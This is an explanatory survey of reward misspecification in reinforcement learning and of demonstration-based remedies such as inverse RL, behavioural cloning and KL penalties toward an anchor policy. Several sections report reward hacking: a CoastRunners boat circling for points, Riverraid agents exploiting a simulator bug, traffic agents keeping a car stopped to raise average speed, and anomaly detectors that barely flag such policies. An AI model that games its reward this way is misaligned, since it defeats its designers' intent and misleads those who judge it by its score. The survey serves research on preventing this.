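# Reward misspecification and the use of demonstrations to supply what a reward function leaves out

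## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Reward misspecification is a fault in the scoring rule that a designer gives to a machine-learning system. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for what it did, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. If the rule omits something people care about, nothing in the training pushes the program to respect it, and the highest-scoring behaviour may be one that nobody wanted.

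One remedy uses demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another competent agent doing the task acceptably. Someone carrying a tray across a room steps round the furniture and the cat, though nobody listed them beforehand. A recording of that walk contains information about these obstacles that a reward for delivering the tray leaves out.

### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that acts. A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot, the position on a chessboard, or the text so far for a language model. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as a motor command, a move or the next fragment of a word. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its action in each state. Many policies are probabilistic, so in a given state the agent might go left 70 per cent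 of the time and right 30 per cent.

After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, treat the reward as a function of the state and the action. One reward says little about how well a policy does in the long run, since a poor move now can set up a good one later. The quantity that counts is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor. For a policy π, the expected return is

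V(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. E stands for the average over all the ways events could unfold while the agent follows π, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ at 1 a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. Practitioners usually pick a value close to 1. Anything below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, provided the rewards themselves are bounded.

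*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must move a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in the way. To apply the formula with invented numbers, suppose the robot receives 10 points when the box arrives and nothing otherwise, with γ at 0.9. If it goes straight through the vase, the box arrives on the third action and the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it goes round, the box arrives on the fifth action and the return is 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56.

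Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high expected return without telling the agent which actions are right, and often without a model of how the environment will respond. The agent observes the state, acts, observes the reward and the next state, and updates its policy. REINFORCE, one of the earliest of these algorithms, runs a whole episode, adds up the reward, and shifts the policy towards the actions in that episode by an amount that depends on the total. Over many episodes, the actions that tend to precede high returns become more common and the others become rarer. An untrained robot might take either route past the vase. The short route gives a higher return, so the robot becomes more likely to take it, and the vase has no effect on the update.

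Gammelli and colleagues explain that the agent must also explore, because an agent that only repeats actions that have been rewarded so far can settle on a mediocre policy. Exploration lets the agent find solutions its designers had not thought of, but it can also lead to behaviour they had not thought to forbid.

### The written reward and the intended objective

The *written reward*, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the function the designer puts into code. The *intended objective*, which many papers call the true reward, is what the designer wants, including whatever was never written down. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between the two that changes which behaviour scores best.

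That last condition matters because almost every written reward is incomplete, and much of the incompleteness is harmless. Suppose the designer of the box-moving robot would count a broken vase as a loss of 5 points. The short route breaks the vase on the second action, so its value to the designer is 8.1 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.6. The designer would therefore prefer the detour, which is worth 6.56, but the written reward favours the short route. A designer who counted the vase as a loss of only 1 point would value the short route at 7.2 and would want the robot to take it. The written reward omits the vase in both cases, but it is misspecified only for the first designer.

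Misspecification is a property of a reward function, and it can exist before any agent trains on that function. *Reward hacking* is behaviour by an agent that earns a high written reward but fails the intended objective. Amodei and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They separate it from "negative side effects", where the reward covers one task and leaves out the rest of the environment. In their sense of reward hacking, some easy solution earns the reward as written but defeats its purpose. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and so switches off its own vision. If it were rewarded for each mess it cleaned up, it might make messes to clean. The term now commonly covers most cases of a high score for the wrong behaviour, such as a boat-race agent that circles for points and a robot dog that moves by vibrating its legs. The wider sense is more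 useful here because a single omission can produce either side effects or hacking in the narrow sense.

Reward misspecification is an error in the reward itself, so the harm would remain, as Amodei and colleagues put it, even with perfect learning and infinite data. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something else that correlated with it in training.

### What a demonstration contains

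A full *demonstration* is a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), often with context such as a description of the task. Some recordings contain only states, such as a film of a person walking, which shows how the limbs moved but not the forces that moved them. Even a complete record of the actions may be of little direct use if the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies, since a robot cannot always execute what a human arm did. Besides human demonstrators, Gammelli and colleagues mention existing control programs, historical data and mixtures of several experts.

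A demonstration records what someone did, but it contains no reward and does not show why they did it. Reward design is hard, optimisers exploit mistakes in it, and letting a robot experiment freely can be costly or dangerous, so showing the task is sometimes easier than describing it. But a demonstration also includes much that has nothing to do with the task, and the learner has to separate what mattered to the demonstrator from what was incidental. Gammelli and colleagues add that demonstrations are not always the right tool. Reinforcement learning may do better where a good simulator makes trial and error cheap and safe, and an inconsistent or mediocre expert may not yield the performance the designer wants.

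Researchers use demonstrations in three main ways, sometimes in combination. Suppose recordings show people carrying boxes across the room that contains the vase, and nearly all of them walk round it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from the recordings by searching for one under which the recorded behaviour would score well. A reward function with no penalty for breaking the vase explains the detours poorly. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the inferred reward.

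*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy demonstrations without using a reward function. It is a form of supervised learning in which the state is the input and the demonstrator's action is the correct output. The resulting policy walks round the vase because the demonstrators did so in that position, and it contains no estimate of what a vase is worth.

The remaining use of demonstrations is to restrain a policy trained on the written reward. The designer fits an *anchor policy* to the demonstrations, then trains a second policy on the written reward and penalises it for moving away from the anchor. The second policy still receives points for delivering the box, but it loses points for taking a route that the demonstrators hardly ever took.

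### KL divergence

Penalising a policy for moving away from an anchor requires a measure of how far it has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For a trained policy p and an anchor policy q in the same state, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

with the sum running over the available actions a. For each action, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by how often the trained policy picks that action.

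Take the choice between the two routes as a single decision, and suppose that the anchor policy goes round the vase 90 per cent of the time and through it 10 per cent. A trained policy that picks each route half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1). That is −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51. Other policies give these values:

| Trained policy: round the vase | Trained policy: through the vase | KL divergence from the anchor |
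|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 |
| 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

The divergence penalizes some departures from the anchor more than others, in a way that suits its purpose. A policy that always makes the demonstrators' usual choice has a divergence close to zero, while one that always makes their rare choice has a divergence about twenty times as large. If the demonstrators had never gone through the vase and the anchor gave that route a probability of exactly zero, any policy that ever took it would have an infinite divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Measured from the anchor to the half-and-half policy, it is 0.37 instead of 0.51.

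After subtracting the divergence from the return, always going through the vase scores 8.1 − 2.30 = 5.80, and always going round it scores 6.56 − 0.11, or about 6.46 when calculated from unrounded values. The detour now scores higher than the short route, although the written reward still has no term for the vase. The penalty only partly solves the problem, because a policy can also mix the two routes, and the best mixture under this penalty goes through the vase about one time in three. A heavier penalty would bring that figure down towards the demonstrators' 10 per cent but no lower, since the anchor policy itself breaks the vase that often.

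### How the two problems met

Researchers were teaching machines by demonstration before most of the concern about rewards arose. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving. In 1997 Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal recorded a person's movements with a pendulum to help a robot arm learn the same task. The goal was easy to state mathematically, but the motions that achieved it were hard to find, and the recording offered a way to avoid searching for them. Demonstrations in this early work mostly saved labour, and engineers did not need them to convey what they wanted.

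Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, reversed the usual question by asking which reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, what it could sense, and a model of its surroundings. The question was useful for science as well as engineering, because nobody can directly observe the reward function of a person or animal. In the same year, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen gave an early example of a specified reward producing unintended behaviour. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

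Ng and Russell (2000) gave the inverse question its standard mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing one. Two assume that the observer knows the entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what observers have in practice. In all three cases, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem the paper calls degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. With this preference, the problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming, but it is a heuristic and does not guarantee that the selected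 reward is the demonstrator's.

By 2018, avoiding a hand-written reward had become part of the definition of inverse reinforcement learning. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe the method as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, "thereby avoiding a manual specification of its reward function".

In the safety literature, Amodei and colleagues sorted machine learning accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, had the right one but found it impractical to evaluate often enough, or had the right one but run into problems during learning. They argued that wrong objectives have general causes, such as sensors that show the agent only part of what matters, and so should be studied as a class rather than treated as individual designers' mistakes.

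The paper mentions demonstrations only in passing among its suggested remedies. One proposal is to learn a reward function from trajectories in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent cannot influence it, though the reward can then no longer improve. Another is to start from a policy known to be safe but mediocre and look for improvements from there. This resembles using an anchor policy, but the paper does not say that the safe policy should come from recordings of people. It calls all of these ideas preliminary and reports no experiments on them.

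A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced toy environments that test for several of the problems, including side effects and reward gaming. With some tuning, the two learning algorithms it tested became good at collecting the reward they could see, but both failed on the problems where that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. The paper describes these failures as expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with such problems.

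## What a hand-written reward leaves out

An agent is indifferent to whatever its reward omits. As Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), the designer therefore has to specify what the agent must not do as well as what it should do. The list of things not to do is much longer, and people easily forget what belongs on it because their surroundings are normally already the way they want them.

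Taking more care when writing a reward only partly helps, because some preferences never come to mind. Someone who asks a colleague to fetch a file doesn't add that the bookcase should stay upright, because it always has. In Shah and colleagues' example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. When they simulated this in a small grid, a robot that planned using only the reward for the door walked over the vase.

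The difficulty of writing a complete reward by hand has been compared to the old frame problem in AI. For a program to reason about actions, someone has to specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Programmers who prove software correct must similarly list the many quantities that a program does not alter.

### The vase in numbers

A simpler version of the vase example replaces discounting with a penalty for each step. The robot earns 10 points at the goal and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes 6 steps but breaks a vase, while the detour takes 8 steps and breaks nothing. If asked, the designer would set the penalty for a broken vase at 5 points.

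| Route | Steps | Written return | Cost of the vase | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Detour | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

The direct route scores higher under the written reward, but the detour scores higher under the intended objective whenever the vase is worth more than the 2 points lost to the extra steps.

Subtracting 5 points for a broken vase fixes the problem in this room, but the designer can add that term only after thinking of the vase, and the next room may contain a sleeping cat or a laptop on a trailing cable. The new term also needs a sensible weight. If the designer subtracts only 1 point, the direct route still scores higher, 3 to 2. With a penalty of 50, chosen to be safe, the robot will walk up to 49 extra steps to save the vase, though the designer would have accepted at most 5.

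### Wrong weights, wrong concepts, wrong scope

A reward can include everything the designer cares about and still be misspecified. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the errors into three types and illustrates them with road traffic.

Suppose a city wants short commutes and also wants drivers to accelerate gently, to reduce carbon emissions. A reward that includes both aims but penalizes hard acceleration too little has the wrong weights. A reward that measures congestion by the average speed of vehicles, when the city cares about the average length of a commute, uses the wrong concept, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological error. A higher average speed doesn't always mean shorter commutes. In one of their simulations, a policy raised the average speed by stopping some cars from joining the highway. If the city measures speeds only on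 highways because monitoring every road costs too much, the reward has the wrong scope, and congestion can move to the local streets.

All three errors can occur with the vase. Subtracting 1 point instead of 5 for breaking it is a wrong weight. Subtracting points for touching the vase is a wrong concept if the robot can knock it over by bumping the table. Subtracting points only for breakages in view of the robot's camera is a wrong scope. The boundaries between these errors are not sharp. Leaving the vase out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-response reward that ignores political cost as a wrong concept.

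A designer can correct a wrong weight by changing a number, but correcting a wrong concept or scope usually requires a new measurement. The designer may have chosen the faulty measurement because the right one was too expensive or did not exist.

### How much an omission can cost

In the vase room, the omission loses the designer 3 points, the difference between −1 and 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when the loss from leaving something out has no limit.

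Their model describes the world by L numerical attributes, and the person's utility U rises with every one of them. Because resources are limited, a constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero, so the attributes cannot all keep increasing. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy that covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers. The robot then changes the world incrementally to maximize the proxy.

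If this process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does cover, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The person might still be better off overall, since the gains could outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives the exact condition for harm, which is that for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will bring the person's utility down to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that the lower bound on a missing attribute is low enough. If the condition fails,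 a robot can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the attribute's value. This is roughly the utility that a little more of the resource buys when the robot spends it on that attribute. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then, with some technical conditions on U and C, the set is compact. Without diminishing returns the result can fail. If two attributes trade one for one and the person values them equally at every level, the robot can drive one up and the other down for ever at no cost to anyone.

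"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. As an invented example, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7.

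| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Written score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score from the hand-written reward rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked midway would conclude that the reward was working, which would be true up to that point.

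When attributes can't fall below zero, the final loss is modest. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall a very long way and a robot that optimises the same proxy indefinitely. The theorem describes this limiting case and doesn't predict how much damage a particular robot will do, since some damage is bounded, as when a vase breaks. The mechanism behind the theorem doesn't need such extreme conditions, because a robot can move resources from what the reward omits to what it counts long before reaching any limit.

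Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the robot can hold every missing attribute constant, a suitable proxy ensures that every gain in score is also a gain in utility, though they concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Alternatively, the person can rewrite the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's corrections. The person must also know which attributes currently matter most, so the guarantee does not cover someone who has forgotten the vase.

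### Writing a longer list

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to drafting a contract, since both involve turning an intention into terms that will guide another party's behaviour. Contracts have gaps because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes time and money. A reward designer could try to reduce the gaps by writing a longer reward, and research on self-driving cars offers some evidence of how well this works.

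In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list eight attributes that a driving reward might include: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They tried to write some of these down, and even progress caused trouble. If the designer gives credit for the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels. Obeying the law is harder to specify because the penalties include fines, lost hours and sometimes prison, which have no obvious common unit. A safe journey can also be unpleasant for passengers, for instance when the driver brakes later than they would like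 and they can't tell whether the driver has seen the obstacle.

One way to combine such terms is to express them all in money. Knox and colleagues found this less hopeless than they had expected, partly because governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure in 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. However, Knox and colleagues did not produce a finished reward.

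They also tested other researchers' published rewards. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and picked 10 for close study, writing to the authors for missing details. Nine gave enough information to calculate a return for two cases: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed scored higher. This can happen when the points for covering half the route exceed the penalty for the crash.

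The other two rewards did badly on a harder test, which measures how often a car can crash before driving scores no better than staying parked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing loses 90. Driving breaks even when the probability p of arriving satisfies 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, so p is 0.9. A car that crashes once for every nine successful trips, or about once every 95 kilometres on a 10-kilometre route, therefore scores as well as a parked one. Knox and colleagues compared the break-even rates of the nine published rewards with the crash rates of human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score at least as well as a parked one.

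The drunk-driver figure is a rough estimate. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But with a factor of 2,000, the calculations could be far off without changing the conclusion.

These researchers presumably did not want cars that crash, but they kept the crash penalty small partly because a reward also has to help the algorithm learn. In the invented example, where arriving earns 10 points, a crash would have to lose a million points to cancel out 100,000 successful trips. An untrained car crashes constantly, so under that penalty it may learn to stay parked and never discover how to drive, whereas a smaller penalty keeps it moving.

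Many designers also add hints to the reward, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, including points for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Of the eight papers with shaping that they studied closely, only two acknowledged using it. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and the hints separately, so that a designer can weaken the hints as the car improves. That would remove one source of error, but the designer would still have to get the true reward right.

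### Trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a first version, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this practice extends beyond driving. Of 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward this way.

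To see how well writing a reward by hand works, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

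Participants could have used the score itself as the reward, giving 1 point for every step on which the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, and any of the algorithms on offer could have learned from it. Instead, 97 per cent of participants added some kind of hint. A reward was valid if the policy with the highest return did as well on the real score as the best possible policy. Of the resulting rewards, 83 per cent were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent were still valid when they were in opposite corners.

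One participant in a study by Booth and colleagues ranked the agent's four possible states, giving 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The ranking seems reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for the whole game, collecting 0.3 points at each step and never eating. Because rewards add up, a small bonus that the agent can collect indefinitely can be worth more than the goal. The study found that 83 per cent of participants judged states one at a time in this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

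Trial and error sometimes catches such mistakes, but the designer tests the reward with only one algorithm and one group of settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the game, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and trained again. If some rewards were better regardless of these settings, their rankings before and after the change should have been similar. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

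Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another reward that did far better with at least one standard algorithm. One abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 over training in favour of one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. A heavily tuned reward may therefore suit only the algorithm its designer used.

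The study covers one toy game, and an hour is a short time. But the participants knew exactly how Booth and colleagues would score them, whereas most designers have no such score to copy. Someone designing a reward for driving, for example, has to work out both what good driving is and how to reward it.

### Whether the right reward exists

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) notes in passing that, in principle, a reward chosen for the purpose can encode any behaviour. This might suggest that all these mistakes show only that people should try harder to find the right reward. The paper's main hypothesis is that an agent maximising one of many possible rewards in a rich environment would develop perception, memory, language and other abilities. The paper distinguishes this from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. A reply, *Scalar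 reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), disputes that a single number suffices. But the main hypothesis of *Reward is enough* would not protect the vase even if it were true. It predicts that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so training on the wrong reward could still produce a very capable robot.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that a suitable reward always exists. They considered *Markov* rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A designer might describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of description, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever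 direction that is, when the state records only its position.

Another of their examples, adapted here, shows why. A robot passes two junctions and turns left or right at each. The designer accepts left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. A Markov reward assigns points to each turn at each junction, so there are four numbers in all. The scores of the two acceptable routes add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable routes. The acceptable routes therefore cannot both score higher than both of the unacceptable ones.

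Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. These gaps therefore occur outside hand-picked examples too, though random sets of policies may not resemble anything a person would want.

The result depends heavily on what the state contains. If the robot's state also recorded which way it turned at the first junction, a reward for turning the other way at the second would solve the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues' restrictions apply to rewards defined on the environment's own state space. It also notes that one of their counterexamples requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. The limits may matter more for some other kinds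 of task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when a Markov reward can express multi-objective tasks, tasks involving attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

None of this explains the broken vase. As long as the state records whether the vase is whole, a suitable Markov reward exists: 10 points for the goal, −1 for each step and −5 for breaking the vase. A correct reward also existed for the food-and-water game, yet more than half of the players wrote an invalid one. In both cases the difficulty is writing the reward, and proving that a suitable one exists doesn't make it easier to write.

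Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that take a description of the environment and the task and either return a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works out how often each policy visits each state. It then looks for a reward that scores the acceptable policies above every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. They used it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways, to build a reward for two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on that reward quickly learned one of the two. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different policies.

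But Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may be unable to write a suitable one. The algorithm also needs the acceptable policies as input, and to list them all, the designer must already have thought of the vase.

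## How optimisation turns an omission into unwanted behaviour

An omission from a written reward function causes harm only when it leads training to an unwanted policy. This can happen in three ways. The agent may get more reward by sacrificing whatever the function leaves out. It may get about the same reward either way, so training does not favour the policy people want. Or a fault in the simulator or scoring code may reward useless behaviour.

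### Trades, ties and faults

A well-known example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

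OpenAI adds that circling scored more than completing the course normally. An agent that finished the race would therefore have scored lower, and more training would not have fixed the problem. Such loops are a common result of adding up small rewards. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) attribute many cases of reward hacking to people misjudging how such rewards accumulate, the same mistake that players of the food-and-water game made.

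In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, an agent controlled the acceleration of a few cars, and they rounded each of its commands to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. When they made the step smaller, giving the agent finer control, the written reward stayed roughly constant but performance on the intended objective fell. Finer control had apparently allowed policies that scored about as well but were worse for drivers, and training settled on one of them. This looks like a tie in written reward, though Pan and colleagues do not call it one, and a small gain in reward may have led training to favour the worse policy. Either way, someone monitoring only the written reward would have seen almost no change.

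In an exact tie, the outcome depends on chance factors such as the network's starting weights or which policy the agent happened to try first. Ties are easy to fix, because even a slight extra preference for the wanted behaviour is enough to break the tie without reducing the written reward. To undo a trade, the extra preference has to outweigh the reward the agent gains from it.

Both simulators and scorers can have faults. In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping the plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the beginning of the level. The simulator kept running, so the plane survived without firing and the agents collected a high reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example of a faulty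 scorer, in which a robot on a small grid should water tomatoes. The written reward also gives the robot credit for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

### Nine flawed rewards

The Riverraid and traffic cases come from a larger experiment in which Pan and colleagues asked whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine such rewards across four environments. The other two environments were a pandemic simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the pandemic simulator, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules each day. In the diabetes simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a flawed reward, then scored it with a separate function that represented the intended objective.

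They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural networks, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also varied training time in Riverraid, how finely the agent could set accelerations in traffic, and the rate of random infection testing in the pandemic, where more testing gives the agent a better view of the outbreak.

| Environment | Flaw in the written reward | Intended objective fell with larger networks | Fell abruptly |
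|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
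| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the intended objective. In four of those five, once the network passed a certain size, the written reward rose quickly, performance on the intended objective dropped suddenly and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions.

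The clearest example is a car joining a highway from a side road. The designer wants short commutes, but the written reward is the average speed of all the vehicles. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to keep the merging car stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second, and that letting one more in would slow all 20 to 20 metres per second. Keeping the twentieth car stopped gives a higher average, 23.75, but its passengers never arrive. This policy earned more of the written reward whatever the size of the network, but only the larger networks found it.

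Whether two of the other declines count as failures depends more on what we assume the designer wants. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of infection may provoke unrest. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but gave more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, their treatment cost more overall, which is a failure only for a patient who puts cost first. When Laidlaw and colleagues reused the simulator, they reversed the roles, making health the intended objective and writing a reward that put saving money on insulin first.

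Four of the misspecified rewards did no harm as the networks grew. Penalising acceleration too little in traffic did not affect the intended objective, and neither did underweighting health in the pandemic or smooth flying in Riverraid. The fourth reward penalised shooting in Riverraid, where the intended objective was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but the score did not suffer because they also flew better and survived much longer, and the plane earns points for passing checkpoints.

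Only one of the experiment's four rewards with wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five that used a wrong concept or scope. Nine cases are too few for a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a reward with poor weights still gives some credit for everything that matters. The four harmless rewards were harmless only with respect to network size. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the reward that undervalued smooth flying, the score on that reward and the intended score first rose together, and then the intended score fell.

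The intended objective may be hard to measure in use, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could spot bad policies without measuring it. Their detectors compared the actions of an unknown policy with those of a trusted one, on five of the traffic and pandemic tasks. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

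The experiment is limited evidence about capability because the networks were small (the trusted one for the highway merge had a single hidden layer of four units) and a larger network is not always a more capable agent. Later work on agents other than language models has reused these environments, but mainly to compare remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both confirm that the flawed rewards produce unwanted behaviour, but neither study is designed to show whether more capable agents behave worse.

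### Correlation before and after training

Checking before training that a written reward rises and falls with the intended objective may not catch a bad reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation when less than 1 per cent of training was complete and again when the written reward was at its highest. It was lower in the trained agents but still high, and in most cases agents did worse on the intended objective even though the correlation was clearly positive. The exception was the highway merge with average speed as the reward, where the correlation was negative.

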